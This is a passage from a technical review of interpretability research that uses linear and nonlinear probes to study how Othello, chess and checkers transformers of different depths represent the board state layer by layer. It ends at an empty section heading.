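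Garg fitted one set of linear probes to the no-flip facts alone and another to the same facts plus the model's activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy on player-relative labels from 80.8% to 98.9%. On absolute colours, accuracy went from 76.8% to 76.7%, so a linear probe gained nothing from them. Because all of these probes are linear, the 18-point gain on player-relative labels is hard to explain unless the model had already computed most of the flips.

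Linear probes can miss information that a model holds in a nonlinear form, which is the opposite weakness to that of nonlinear probes. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider linear probes inadequate. Measuring how linearly a model encodes the board therefore requires fitting both kinds of probe to the same labels.

### What is left for larger models to improve

Garg made this comparison on the released random-game model in October 2026, using 1,000 newly generated random games. The scores below come from the best layer for each set of labels, which was layer 5 for absolute colours and layer 6 for player-relative labels.

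| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Linearity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute colours | 74.5% | 89.2% | 14.7 points |
| Player-relative | 98.6% | 98.5% | −0.1 points |

On player-relative labels, the linear and nonlinear probes differ by only 0.1 points, well within the 95% confidence intervals of about half a point either side of each score. A small gap could still appear with more data, because Garg fitted his probes to only about 4,700 positions per square and nonlinear probes need more examples. On absolute colours, his nonlinear probe scored 89.2%, compared with 98.3% for Li and colleagues' probe.

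Any gap at the best layer must be small, however. No probe can score above 100%, so the gap cannot be larger than the linear probe's error rate:

$$G_l \le 1 - A_l^{\text{linear}}$$

Nanda and colleagues' linear probe had an error rate of 0.4% at layer 7, so a nonlinear probe could improve accuracy there by at most 0.4 percentage points on the same test games. A larger Othello model therefore has almost no room to encode the board more linearly at its best layer.

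A nonlinear probe could outperform the linear one by more in the early layers. At layer 1, the linear probe gets 90.9% of the squares right, so the gap could be as large as about 9 points. The nonlinear probe for absolute colours scored only 88.6% at this layer, which gives no sign of a large gap, but that probe also had to account for whose turn it was. Garg reports nonlinear scores only for the best layer. Larger models could in principle encode the board more linearly in their early layers, but nobody seems to have checked.

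Testing models of different sizes with linear probes alone can't show whether larger models encode the board more linearly, because a higher score could also mean that they encode it more completely. Suppose linear probe accuracy rises from 95% in a small model to 99% in a large one. If nonlinear probes would also score 95% and 99%, the large model encodes the board more completely, and neither model has a gap between linear and nonlinear accuracy. If nonlinear probes would score 99% on both models, the boards are equally complete and the large model's is encoded more linearly.

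All three published sweeps of board-game transformers, by Hazineh and colleagues, Karvonen, and Joshi and colleagues, used only linear probes. There appears to be no sweep that used both linear and nonlinear probes. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites Hazineh and colleagues as showing that linear board representations grow stronger with depth. Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes become more accurate in deeper layers, but this could be entirely because those layers represent the board more completely. The claim that larger models encode boards more linearly is therefore untested.

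Studies of other kinds of models have compared linear and nonlinear probes, but not across model sizes. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two systems that simulate the video games Breakout and Pong, and found a difference of at most 0.06 between the two types of probe. The systems differ in architecture, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of size. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) made 48 comparisons on a model that controls robots. The nonlinear probes never did significantly better, and they scored lower in 42 cases. A well-fitted nonlinear probe should at least roughly match a linear one, so the lower scores are probably due to the difficulty of fitting nonlinear probes.

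It is unclear whether a proper test would find that size changes how linearly the board is encoded. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear representations may arise because matrix multiplication can easily extract the features each neuron uses. This applies to transformers of any size, so it gives no particular reason to expect larger ones to encode the board more linearly. Nanda and colleagues also expected their findings to apply to larger language models, but did not test this.

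Width could matter more in chess than in Othello. A linear probe needs two independent directions to separate the three states of an Othello square, so the full board needs at most 128, which fit easily into a 512-dimensional residual stream. Chess has 13 states per square and would need $12 \times 64 = 768$ directions, so some must overlap in a stream of that width. Linear probes can still work well because a chessboard never holds more than 32 pieces, but a wider model would have more room to keep the directions for different pieces apart. Karvonen's two chess models are both 512 wide, so comparing them can't show whether extra width helps.

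A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same games and fit both kinds of probe to player-relative labels at every layer. Much of the code needed has been public since 2023, but later Othello studies have often used the original 8-layer model, as Garg and Cao and colleagues did in 2026.

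## Othello models of one to eight layers

Hazineh and colleagues appear to have published the only set of Othello models trained the same way at several depths. They found that the first layer encodes the board about equally well in models with one, four and eight layers, and that later layers encode it more accurately, so deeper models end up with a more accurate representation of the board.

### The models and their legal moves

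The models had one to eight layers, with one or eight attention heads per layer, and all trained on more than 20 million random games. During training, Hazineh and colleagues regularly measured how often the predicted next move was legal, using 29,500 predictions from 500 validation games. They list final rates of 94.9%, 98.6%, 99.7%, 99.6% and 99.9%.

The paper's text links only the lowest rate to a particular model, the one with one layer and one head. If the rates are listed from the smallest model to the largest, 98.6% belongs to the one-layer model with eight heads and 99.9% to the eight-layer model with eight heads. This order fits the statement that the larger models exceed 99%. It would also mean that splitting a single layer's attention among eight heads cut illegal moves from 5.1% to 1.4% without adding parameters. The rates of 99.7% and 99.6% differ by only about 30 predictions,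 too few to rank two models with one reported run each.

A model can make mostly legal moves without representing the board accurately, because it gets full credit for naming one legal move. It can pick a square that is clearly legal and be wrong about much of the rest of the board. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, a longer account of the same experiments, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang suggest that the one-layer model may succeed by memorization, because editing its encoded board did not change its moves. However, it can't have memorized whole games, since it has about 3 million parameters and trained on more than a billion moves. It more likely learned rules of thumb about which squares tend to be legal.

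### How the error falls from layer to layer

Hazineh and colleagues fitted a linear probe with player-relative labels at every layer of every model. Chiu and colleagues add that the probes trained on 59 positions from each of over a million games. The accuracies below are for the model with eight layers and eight heads, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Layer | Square accuracy | Error rate | Error as a fraction of the previous layer's | Wrong squares per board |
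|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 9.2% | – | 5.9 |
| 2 | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.3 |

Each layer from the second to the sixth removes between 41% and 47% of the errors left by the layer before. The error rate after layer $l$ is close to

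$$e_l \approx 9.2\% \times 0.56^{\,l-1} \qquad (l \le 6)$$

If the trend had continued, the error would have been about 0.3% at layer 7 and 0.2% at layer 8. Instead, it stayed at 0.5%, a difference too large to be due to rounding.

Layer 2 raises probe accuracy by 4 percentage points and layer 6 by only 0.4, but each removes a little under half of the remaining errors. Chiu and colleagues write that the probes had converged after layer 5, but the error rate still fell from 0.9% to 0.5% at layer 6.

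Some of the remaining error may come from skipped turns, which the move list doesn't mark. A model that fails to detect a skipped turn swaps "mine" and "yours" for every disc on the board. With discs on about 54% of squares, swapping them in 1% of positions would produce an error rate of about 0.5%. Garg found that the 8-layer model released by Li and colleagues predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those after a skipped turn. The model evidently detects most skipped turns, but not necessarily all. Nobody seems to have measured how much skipped turns contribute to the probe's errors.

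### The same layer in shallow and deep models

Hazineh and colleagues report the smaller models' probe results only as plotted curves. They describe the first-layer accuracies and losses as similar for models with one, four and eight layers, but don't give a figure for the difference. They also say that all the models encode the board about equally well at a given layer. A difference of half a percentage point would be hard to see on such a curve, but at layer 4 it would be nearly a third of the error. The curves can therefore rule out a large effect of depth on the early layers, but not a modest one.

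Probe accuracy at a given layer seems to depend mainly on how many layers have run so far, and hardly at all on how many follow. The first layer is the same size in all of these models, assuming they share a width of 512, and later layers could affect its output only through training. A one-layer model has to predict moves directly from its first layer, so training might have favoured the scores of legal moves over a readable board. In a four-layer model, training might have put more of the board into the early layers to leave the later ones for choosing a move. The curves show no clear sign of either effect.

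All three models reach about 90% probe accuracy at layer 1, so extra depth doesn't make the board state decodable at an earlier layer. Layer 1 is the end of the one-layer model, a quarter of the way through the four-layer model and an eighth of the way through the eight-layer model. Measuring by fraction of depth would therefore rank the eight-layer model as earliest by a wide margin, even though probe accuracy at its first layer is no higher than in the other two models.

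Probes on the best layer are more accurate in deeper models. If the four-layer model follows the eight-layer model's curve up to its last layer, its lowest error rate is about 1.7%, more than three times the eight-layer model's 0.5%. On the same assumption, a six-layer model would do as well as an eight-layer one. These are projections from a single curve, and the real four-layer model could do worse if its last layer has to lose some board information to predict moves.

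*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* claims that board representations grow stronger with depth. This is fair if it refers to each model's best layer, but the sweep gives no evidence that a given layer encodes the board better in a deeper model.

The sweep can't separate the effects of depth and parameter count, but adding parameters in later layers leaves probe accuracy at the first layer about the same. A wider first layer might still encode more of the board, but this sweep doesn't test that.

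### Which moves the attention heads collect

The attention heads give some idea of what the first layer does. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of the eight-layer model by which moves they attend to, and the table shows the percentage of each type in each layer. A head that behaves the same way in every game counts for 12.5% of its layer. Some percentages aren't multiples of 12.5% because some heads change type between games.

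| Layer | Moves of the player to move | Opponent's moves | First move of the game | Last move or the one before | Other | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 12.6 | 0.5 |
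| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 0 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 0.5 |

More than 60% of the heads in each of the first six layers collect one player's moves, but only 22% do in layer 7 and 27% in layer 8. The probe error stops falling at the same point. This suggests that these heads help to build the board representation and that the last two layers mostly do something else, such as choosing a move. Hazineh and colleagues similarly propose that the representation is largely complete from layer 5 onwards. However, the evidence is only that two changes occur at the same depth in one model, and a head's attention pattern doesn't establish what the head contributes. Chiu and colleagues note that inactive heads may simply attend to the first token by default.

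The one-layer, eight-head model has the same kinds of heads. If no turn has been skipped, one layer is enough to recover who placed each disc in a game of any length, because one head can collect every second move and another can collect the rest.

What these heads write into the residual stream is less clear. Chiu and colleagues examined the matrices that determine this in the one-layer model. Because a square can't be played twice, they expected the heads not to promote moves already played. The matrices' eigenvalues would be mostly positive if the heads copied their input, but about half were negative. This fits the expectation, but the matrices otherwise looked random, and Chiu and colleagues could not explain them.

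In a model with one head per layer, a single head could encode both players' moves by giving one player's moves more weight than the other's. Each square would then have a strong signal, a weak signal or none, and a linear probe can distinguish three such levels. Hazineh and colleagues don't report whether their one-head models work this way.

### Why flips take more layers

Knowing who placed each disc is not enough to recover the board, because a flip can depend on an earlier flip. In the opening described earlier, Black plays d3 and turns d4 black, then White plays c5 and turns d5 white. Black can now play f6, which traps the white disc on e5 between f6 and d4. This move is legal only because d4 turned black two moves earlier. Someone who knew only who placed each disc would think d4 was still white and f6 was illegal. After f6, they would have the wrong colour for d4, d5 and e5, three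 of the seven discs on the board.

Attention heads can gather all the moves at once, but the model has to work out a chain of flips like this one in order, at least if it follows the rules exactly. This would explain why the first layer has a rough board in models of every depth and why further layers improve it.

The no-flip floor provides a test. If the first layer recovered only who had played on each square and when, a probe on it should score about 81% with player-relative labels, or 80% if the floor too comes from a linear classifier. The actual score is 90.8%. As a share of the headroom above the floor, this is

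$$U = \frac{0.908 - 0.81}{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.52$$

The floor and the probe score come from different studies and different games, but the gap between them is probably too large for this to matter. The released model also has almost the same first-layer score.

The gain looks larger when only the discs are counted. If the first-layer probe identifies nearly all the empty squares, its errors fall on the 54% of squares that hold a disc, and it gets about $1 - 0.092/0.54$, or 83%, of the discs right. By layer 6, the probe gets about 99% of them right. The no-flip floor is 65%, and guessing would get half.

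The first layer already accounts for about half of the probe accuracy that depends on flips, so it can't be recording only who played where and leaving all the flips to later layers.

One explanation is that the first layer predicts many flips without working through the game. It can use every move in the game, whereas the classifier behind Garg's floor has no information about who played on the neighbouring squares. For example, if a player has recently placed discs on both sides of an opposing disc, that disc has probably flipped, and a feed-forward network could detect this pattern in one step. The later layers would then correct predictions that are wrong because another disc had changed colour first.

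A better baseline would be a classifier that gets the complete list of who played where but never simulates a flip. If this classifier also reached about 91%, guesses from the positions of the moves could account for everything the first layer encodes. If it scored well below that, the first layer would have to be computing something closer to real flips. Nobody appears to have published such a baseline.

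Other work on the eight-layer model supports parts of this account. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in the feed-forward network of layer 2, counting from 1 (Cao and colleagues number this network 1 because they count from 0). According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the neuron fires after a move that traps discs and updates the model's encoded board to flip them. Lin and colleagues stress that they don't yet understand most of how the model computes the board.

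Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that track the contents of particular squares. In layer 1, these features concentrated on the corners and edges of the board. In layers 2 and 4, more of them tracked central squares, where discs flip often. We would expect this if the first layer gets the easy squares right and later layers deal with repeated flips. They also looked for features marking discs that can never flip again, such as those in corners. They found the most in layers 2 to 4, but the individual features varied between random seeds, and they caution that these features may only detect corners and edges.

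The steady fall in error could have at least two explanations. Each layer might resolve one more link in every chain of flips, in which case the remaining errors would be on discs at the end of longer chains, and these could easily become rarer by a constant factor with each layer. Alternatively, the model might use a collection of rules of thumb, each correcting some of the mistakes left by the previous ones. Measuring the errors separately for discs with short and long chains of flips would help to decide between these explanations.

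### Later measurements of the eight-layer model

Later studies confirm the general shape of the eight-layer profile. Du and colleagues trained their own model with eight layers, eight heads and a width of 512, and fitted linear probes for two seeds. Accuracy rose over the layers for both seeds, but they report it only in a plot. *MetaOthello* also finds that probes do worse on earlier layers than on later ones, whether the model was trained on one version of Othello or two at once. Probes were somewhat less accurate on the models trained on two versions, so the same architecture seems to represent each board slightly less well when it has to learn more than one set of rules.

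In 2026, Cao and colleagues published new figures for the last three layers. They fitted a linear probe to the released model using 20,000 games and tested it on 1,000 others. Their layers 5, 6 and 7 are layers 6, 7 and 8 in this report.

| Study | Model | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Li and colleagues' | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | their own | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
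| Cao and colleagues | Li and colleagues' | 99.40% | 99.48% | 99.43% |

The three studies report accuracies within about 0.1 percentage points of each other at every layer, despite using two separately trained models and different amounts of data for the probes. The plateau at about 99.5% is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Skipped turns could have caused part of the plateau if researchers had labelled the squares by assuming that players always alternate. Cao and colleagues replayed every game to establish whose turn it was, and their accuracy still levelled off at the same value.

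*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that Nanda and colleagues' probes exceed 99% "from the end of layer four onwards". If it counts layers from 0, as Nanda and colleagues do, this is layer 5 counting from 1, where the sweep's eight-layer model reaches 99.1%. Reading it as layer 4 would then place the result one layer too early, which matters because the probe error rate falls by nearly half with each layer.

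All of these later models have eight layers, so comparing them can't show the effect of depth. No newer study seems to vary the size of Othello models, so the finding that shallow and deep models have equally good first layers still rests on the curves that Hazineh and colleagues published in 2023.

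## Chess models of eight and sixteen layers

Published probe results seem to exist for only two chess models that differ in depth alone. Probes make fewer than half as many errors on the 16-layer model as on the 8-layer model, but the 16-layer model takes about twice as many layers to reach a comparable accuracy. In the Othello sweep, by contrast, shallow and deep models encoded the board about equally well at the same layer.

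### Two models trained on the same games

Karvonen trained both models, which have 25 and 50 million parameters, at width 512 with eight attention heads per layer. Both learned from the same 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess, in 600,000 batches of 100 sequences of 1,023 characters. That is about 61 billion characters, or nine passes through the data. Because the data were the same, they can't explain any difference between the models. The learning rate and other training settings were also the same. The effect of size can't be separated from that of computation, however, because the larger model used about twice as much. It took 38 hours on four graphics cards, while the smaller one took 72 hours on one card of the same type.

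The larger model plays better. It makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the smaller one. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300, the larger model scored 64% and the smaller one 46%. Karvonen also checked 100 of the games for copying, and by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data.

Each layer has its own 64 linear probes, one per square, which classify the square as one of 13 states. The probes for White's moves read the residual stream at the full stop before the move, as in "1.e4 e5 2.", and those for Black's moves read it at the space before the move. Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games that neither model had trained on and tested them on another 10,000. The models have the same width, so their probes are equally flexible.

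In Karvonen's *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, a linear probe was less accurate when it ignored whose turn it was. Fitted to absolute colours on every move, it scored 86%. This is higher than the 75% that such probes get in Othello, probably because a chess piece's colour is partly predictable from its location. White's pieces start at one end of the board, and many stay there.

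The published accuracies probably come from the probes for White's moves only. In the code for the experiments, *chess_llm_interpretability*, a saved probe of that type has an expected accuracy of 99.07%, which rounds to the paper's figure for the 8-layer model. The code also discards games shorter than 365 characters, about half of them, and cuts the rest to that length, which is about 33 turns if 1,023 characters hold about 92. If the paper's test games were processed the same way, its accuracies do not cover long endgames. This affects both models equally, but the gap between them might be different later in the game.

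### Fewer than half the errors

The table gives the accuracy of each model's best probe and some figures calculated from it.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Square accuracy | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Square accuracy, random weights | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Error rate | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong squares per board | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Perfect boards, if errors are independent | 56% | 77% |
| Perfect boards, if every wrong board has two wrong squares | 71% | 87% |

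The figures for independent errors are probably too low, because a missed move tends to produce two wrong squares. The last row gives the figures for errors that always come in such pairs. Karvonen doesn't report how many boards the probes got entirely right, so both rows are estimates.

The untrained networks score almost the same at both depths, with the deeper one slightly lower. Extra layers alone therefore don't make the board easier to decode, so the larger model's advantage must come from what it learned. Random variation in the test games is also unlikely to explain it, because 10,000 games of about 33 turns give the probe about 21 million squares to classify. Rounding matters a little more, because the true ratio of the two error rates could be anywhere between about 1.9 and 2.7.

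How well the probes fit has a larger effect. In the post, Karvonen reported probe accuracies of 98.0% and 98.6% for what appear to be the same two models, with the same rates of legal moves. The larger model's error rate was 30% lower than the smaller model's in the post and 56% lower in the paper. Adding about one percentage point to each of the paper's error rates gives almost exactly the earlier ones. Poorly fitted probes would have this effect because they add errors to both models' results, which makes the models look more alike. Probe errors may also account for some of the 0.9% and 0.4% error rates in the paper, in which case the larger model's real advantage is greater than the published figures suggest.

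The post also includes a second 16-layer model, trained on games in which Stockfish played White at full strength against versions of itself of varying strength. Probes on this model were 99.2% accurate, an error rate of 0.8% compared with 1.4% for the 16-layer model trained on human games. Changing the training games reduced the error rate by 43%, more than the 30% reduction from doubling the depth. The comparison is loose because Karvonen doesn't state which games the probes were tested on, and Stockfish's games may be easier to track than human games.

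### Which squares account for the gain

The paper also reports an F1 score for each of the 13 states, measured at layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one. "Own" pieces belong to the player about to move.

| State | 8 layers | 16 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's pawn | 0.980 | 0.997 | +0.017 |
| Opponent's rook | 0.973 | 0.987 | +0.014 |
| Opponent's bishop | 0.985 | 0.996 | +0.011 |
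| Own rook | 0.986 | 0.995 | +0.009 |
| Opponent's knight | 0.986 | 0.993 | +0.007 |
| Own knight | 0.991 | 0.997 | +0.006 |
| Own queen | 0.992 | 0.998 | +0.006 |
| Own bishop | 0.994 | 0.998 | +0.004 |
| Empty | 0.993 | 0.997 | +0.004 |
| Opponent's queen | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.000 |
| Own king | 0.998 | 0.997 | −0.001 |
| Opponent's king | 0.985 | 0.983 | −0.002 |
| Own pawn | 0.997 | 0.994 | −0.003 |

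Nine states score higher in the 16-layer model, one is unchanged and three score slightly lower. The declines are small enough to be due to chance in training, but the table does not show that a larger model represents every piece better. The opponent's king has the lowest score of any state in the 16-layer model, although there is always exactly one on the board and its square changes only when it moves or castles. There seems to be no published explanation.

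These scores can be converted into wrong squares. Each wrong square counts once as a miss for its true state and once as a false alarm for another state, so when the scores are close to 1,

$$\text{wrong squares per board} \approx \sum_c n_c\,(1 - F_c)$$

where $n_c$ is the average number of squares in state $c$ and $F_c$ is the F1 score. Suppose a typical position has 38 empty squares and, on each side, six pawns and two rooks. The empty squares then account for $38 \times 0.004$, or 0.15, of the 0.32 wrong squares that the larger model avoids. The opponent's pawns account for another 0.10 and the four rooks for 0.05. Nearly half the gain therefore comes from empty squares, even though their score rises by only 0.004. Many of these errors probably mirror errors about pieces, because a piece that the probe leaves on its old square also hides an empty one.

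Rooks may have more room to improve because the notation often leaves out information about them. A move such as "Re1" doesn't identify which rook moved unless both could have reached the square, and the notation for castling doesn't include the rook's move. Each bishop stays on squares of one colour, so normally only one can reach a given square. In the smaller model, rooks score lower than bishops on both sides.

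In both models, the probes are less accurate for the opponent's pieces than for those of the player to move. In the smaller model, the average score across the six piece types is 0.982 for the opponent's pieces and 0.993 for the player's own. In the larger model, the scores are 0.990 and 0.996. The probes read the activations just after the opponent has moved, so the latest change to the board usually involves an opposing piece, and the model has had the fewest tokens in which to process it. This could explain the difference, but confirming it would require sorting the errors by how recently each piece moved.

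### Layer 6 and layer 12

Karvonen reports that probe accuracy peaks at layer 6 in the eight-layer model and reaches a comparable level at layer 12 in the sixteen-layer model. Both layers are 75% of the way through their models if the numbering starts from 1, but if it starts from 0, they are the seventh of 8 and the thirteenth of 16, or 88% and 81% of the way through.

The accuracy curves number layers from 1. The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* numbers them from 0, and its plotting script adds 1 to each number before drawing the curves. The saved board probes are labeled 5 for the 8-layer model and 11 for the 16-layer model, and the blog post uses these unconverted numbers to describe the same result. The paper is inconsistent in one appendix table, which numbers the layers from 1 while its caption refers to the fifth as layer 4. That table concerns interventions and doesn't affect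 the probe results.

The paper shows accuracy at each layer only in a plot, but the repository's automated tests list expected values for the 8-layer model. These values come from a short fitting run on 5,000 games, and the tests pass if results are within 3 percentage points of them.

| Layer | Square accuracy | Error rate | Error as a fraction of the previous layer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 25.5% | – |
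| 2 | 74.6% | 25.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0.70 |
| 6 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0.14 |
| 7 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 1.16 |
| 8 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 1.77 |

At layers 1 and 2, the probes do no better than on an untrained network. Accuracy then rises slowly through layer 5, and the error rate falls by 86% from layer 5 to layer 6. In Othello, probes on the first layer already get about 91% of squares right, and the error then falls steadily. Probe accuracy in the chess model also drops after its peak, with the error rate doubling between layers 6 and 8. The last layers have to produce scores for the next character, which at this point is only the first character of a move, so there is less need to keep the whole board readable.

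The equal fractions are approximate. Accuracy in the 8-layer model passes 98% between the ends of layers 5 and 6, or 63 to 75% of the way through. If the 16-layer model passes a similar level between layers 11 and 12, that is 69 to 75% of the way through. These ranges overlap, so the two models may reach that accuracy at the same relative depth, but one could also reach it earlier by several per cent of the network. A different accuracy threshold could change the comparison.

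The result is clearer in absolute terms, because a difference of six layers is much larger than any uncertainty in reading the curves. The first six layers of the 16-layer model have the same shape as those of the 8-layer model and trained on the same games, so they could in principle have learned the same computation and produced a board with 99.1% of squares correct by layer 6. Chess therefore doesn't require as many steps as the larger model takes to compute the board.

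### Why the deeper model might take longer

Training rewards a model only for its final predictions. As long as the board is computed before the layers that use it, the training loss doesn't directly favour finishing it at layer 6 over layer 12. Finishing early could still help indirectly, because a model with a complete board at layer 6 would have ten layers left for choosing a move. Karvonen notes that this would seem the most efficient approach. The larger model doesn't work this way, which suggests either that the extra layers would do little to improve its predictions or that training didn't find this solution.

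Another possibility is that the model starts choosing a move before it has finished computing the board. In the blog post, Karvonen took the late appearance of the board state as a sign that the network calculates many things in parallel. The paper develops this into a hypothesis that the model works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers. Skill probes are most accurate at the last layer of both models, which fits the hypothesis. The evidence for parallel work is still indirect, because probe accuracy shows when information becomes readable, not when the model uses it.

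The board state may also appear late partly because the probes are linear. Error drops from 13.7% to 1.9% at one layer, which is hard to explain if that layer had to compute most of the board from scratch. More likely, earlier layers had already computed much of it and stored the results in a form that a linear probe can't read. The larger model might similarly have most of the information well before layer 12 and convert it later. Nonlinear probes would be the most direct way to check, but Karvonen fitted none.

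Finally, each size has only one training run. A second 16-layer model, started from different random weights, might have a readable board at layer 9 or layer 14. Large variation seems less likely because two separately trained 8-layer Othello models had nearly identical profiles, but nobody seems to have tested this for 16 layers or for chess.

Repeated runs of the 16-layer model would help to choose between these explanations. If training does not favor any particular layer for completing the board, that layer should vary a good deal between runs. If the model tends to spread the computation over all its layers, the board should be complete close to layer 12 in each run. Testing more depths would also help, since proportional spreading predicts complete boards at about layers 6, 9, 12 and 18 in models with 8, 12, 16 and 24 layers. A rule that the board must be ready a fixed number of layers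 before the end already fits poorly, because the 8-layer model has two layers left after its board is complete and the 16-layer model has four.

Researchers could also encourage the model to represent the board earlier by adding a term to the training loss that rewards a correct board at layer 6. If the 16-layer model then reached 99% probe accuracy there without predicting moves any worse, computing the board late would make no difference to its move prediction. If its predictions got worse, the early layers were probably doing something else useful.

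The analysis notebook in *chess_llm_interpretability* may provide a third depth, since it lists probe results for a 6-layer chess model that neither the paper nor the post reports. If the layer where the probe is most accurate scales in proportion to depth, it would be layer 4 or 5 in this model, even though the layer-5 probe on the 8-layer model still gets about 14% of squares wrong in the short run. No newer study appears to have trained chess models at several sizes and probed them all in the same way.

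### How a chess model could compute the board

Knowing the algorithm a model uses to compute the board state would help explain the role of depth, because the algorithm would set a minimum number of layers. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025), a workshop paper, proposes such an algorithm for a GPT-2-style transformer trained on chess games in PGN notation. Probing studies had established that such models have linear board representations but hadn't explained how they arise. Because the paper covers a single transformer, it can't show whether deeper models run the same algorithm over more layers or use a different one.

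The chess models read the notation one character at a time, so they first have to combine "N", "f" and "3" into a single move. An attention head can do this by collecting the preceding characters at the last character of the move. A head can only gather combinations that an earlier layer has formed, so the residual stream at the next full stop can't collect complete moves until a later layer. This would explain why linear probes find almost nothing in the first two layers of the 8-layer model. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* also found almost no board information after the first layer of a chess model, which is consistent with this explanation. Othello models get each move as one token and can start collecting moves immediately.

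Once the moves are assembled, part of the board is easy to recover. The last piece to arrive on a square is still there unless it has moved away or been captured en passant (a rare pawn capture in which the capturing pawn lands on a different square from the one the captured pawn occupied). Ordinary captures need no separate step because the capturing piece becomes the latest arrival on the square. A model could find the latest arrival on all 64 squares in parallel, however long the game is.

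Departures are harder to track because PGN usually omits the square a piece came from. Working out which rook moved to e1, for example, may require the positions of both rooks and of any pieces between them and e1. Those positions can depend on earlier departures, so the model may need either several layers to resolve the departures in order or rules of thumb that are usually right.

If the delay comes mainly from working out which square each piece left, probes should recover the board several layers earlier in a model trained on the notation of Toshniwal and colleagues, which names both squares of every move. Training 8-layer and 16-layer models on both notations would show whether the larger model still takes twice as many layers when the departure square is given.

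## Checkers models, and separating size from data and width

In the only published size sweep for checkers, deeper models represent the board more accurately, and most of the gain comes from their extra layers. But all the accuracies are much lower than in Othello or chess, and the models trained on only 22,607 human games. Experiments on Othello and chess show that the amount and kind of training data can matter as much as model size.

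### Four checkers models

Joshi and colleagues trained models of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers on the same games, with the same width (512) and settings. They fitted a linear probe for each square and layer on half of the probing data and tested it on the other half. The probes classify each square as mine, yours or empty, so they don't distinguish ordinary pieces from kings, which have reached the far side of the board and can also move backwards. The accuracies cover only the 32 dark squares. Including the light squares, which are always empty, would raise one model's accuracy from 86.6% to 93.3%.

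The table gives the percentage of dark squares each probe classified correctly. The last two columns are for an 8-layer model trained on random games and an untrained 8-layer network.

| Layer | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model | 8-layer model | 8 layers, random games | 8 layers, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| 2 | – | 79.2 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
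| 3 | – | – | 79.2 | 80.6 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| 4 | – | – | 80.0 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 82.3 | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 85.3 | 87.2 | 75.6 |
| 7 | – | – | – | 86.6 | 86.5 | 75.6 |
| 8 | – | – | – | 84.8 | 83.5 | 75.7 |

Untrained networks score about 76% at every depth, so most of each accuracy comes from information that training didn't add. Checkers has no published floor, so the headroom formula has to use the random-weight baseline $R$ instead:

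$$\frac{A - R}{1 - R}$$

This is the share of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect board that training closes.

| Model | Best layer | Accuracy | Untrained, same layer | Share of gap closed | Wrong squares out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1 | 72.6% | 76.1% | −15% | 8.8 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 79.2% | 76.4% | 12% | 6.7 |
| 4 layers | 4 | 80.0% | 76.1% | 16% | 6.4 |
| 8 layers | 7 | 86.6% | 75.6% | 45% | 4.3 |

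Going from two layers to four adds 4 percentage points to the share, while going from four to eight adds 29. Even the 8-layer model gets more than four squares wrong per board on average, while the chess model of the same size gets fewer than one of 64 wrong.

The 1-layer model scores below its untrained version. It also never learned to produce a valid game, whereas a 1-layer Othello model makes legal moves about 95% of the time. The difference between the two games probably comes from the notation. Like the chess models, a checkers model has to combine characters into moves before it can collect the moves, and one layer can't do both. Training may then have taught the model to predict characters from the last few, losing the traces of earlier moves that survive in an untrained network.

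### Comparing the same layer across models

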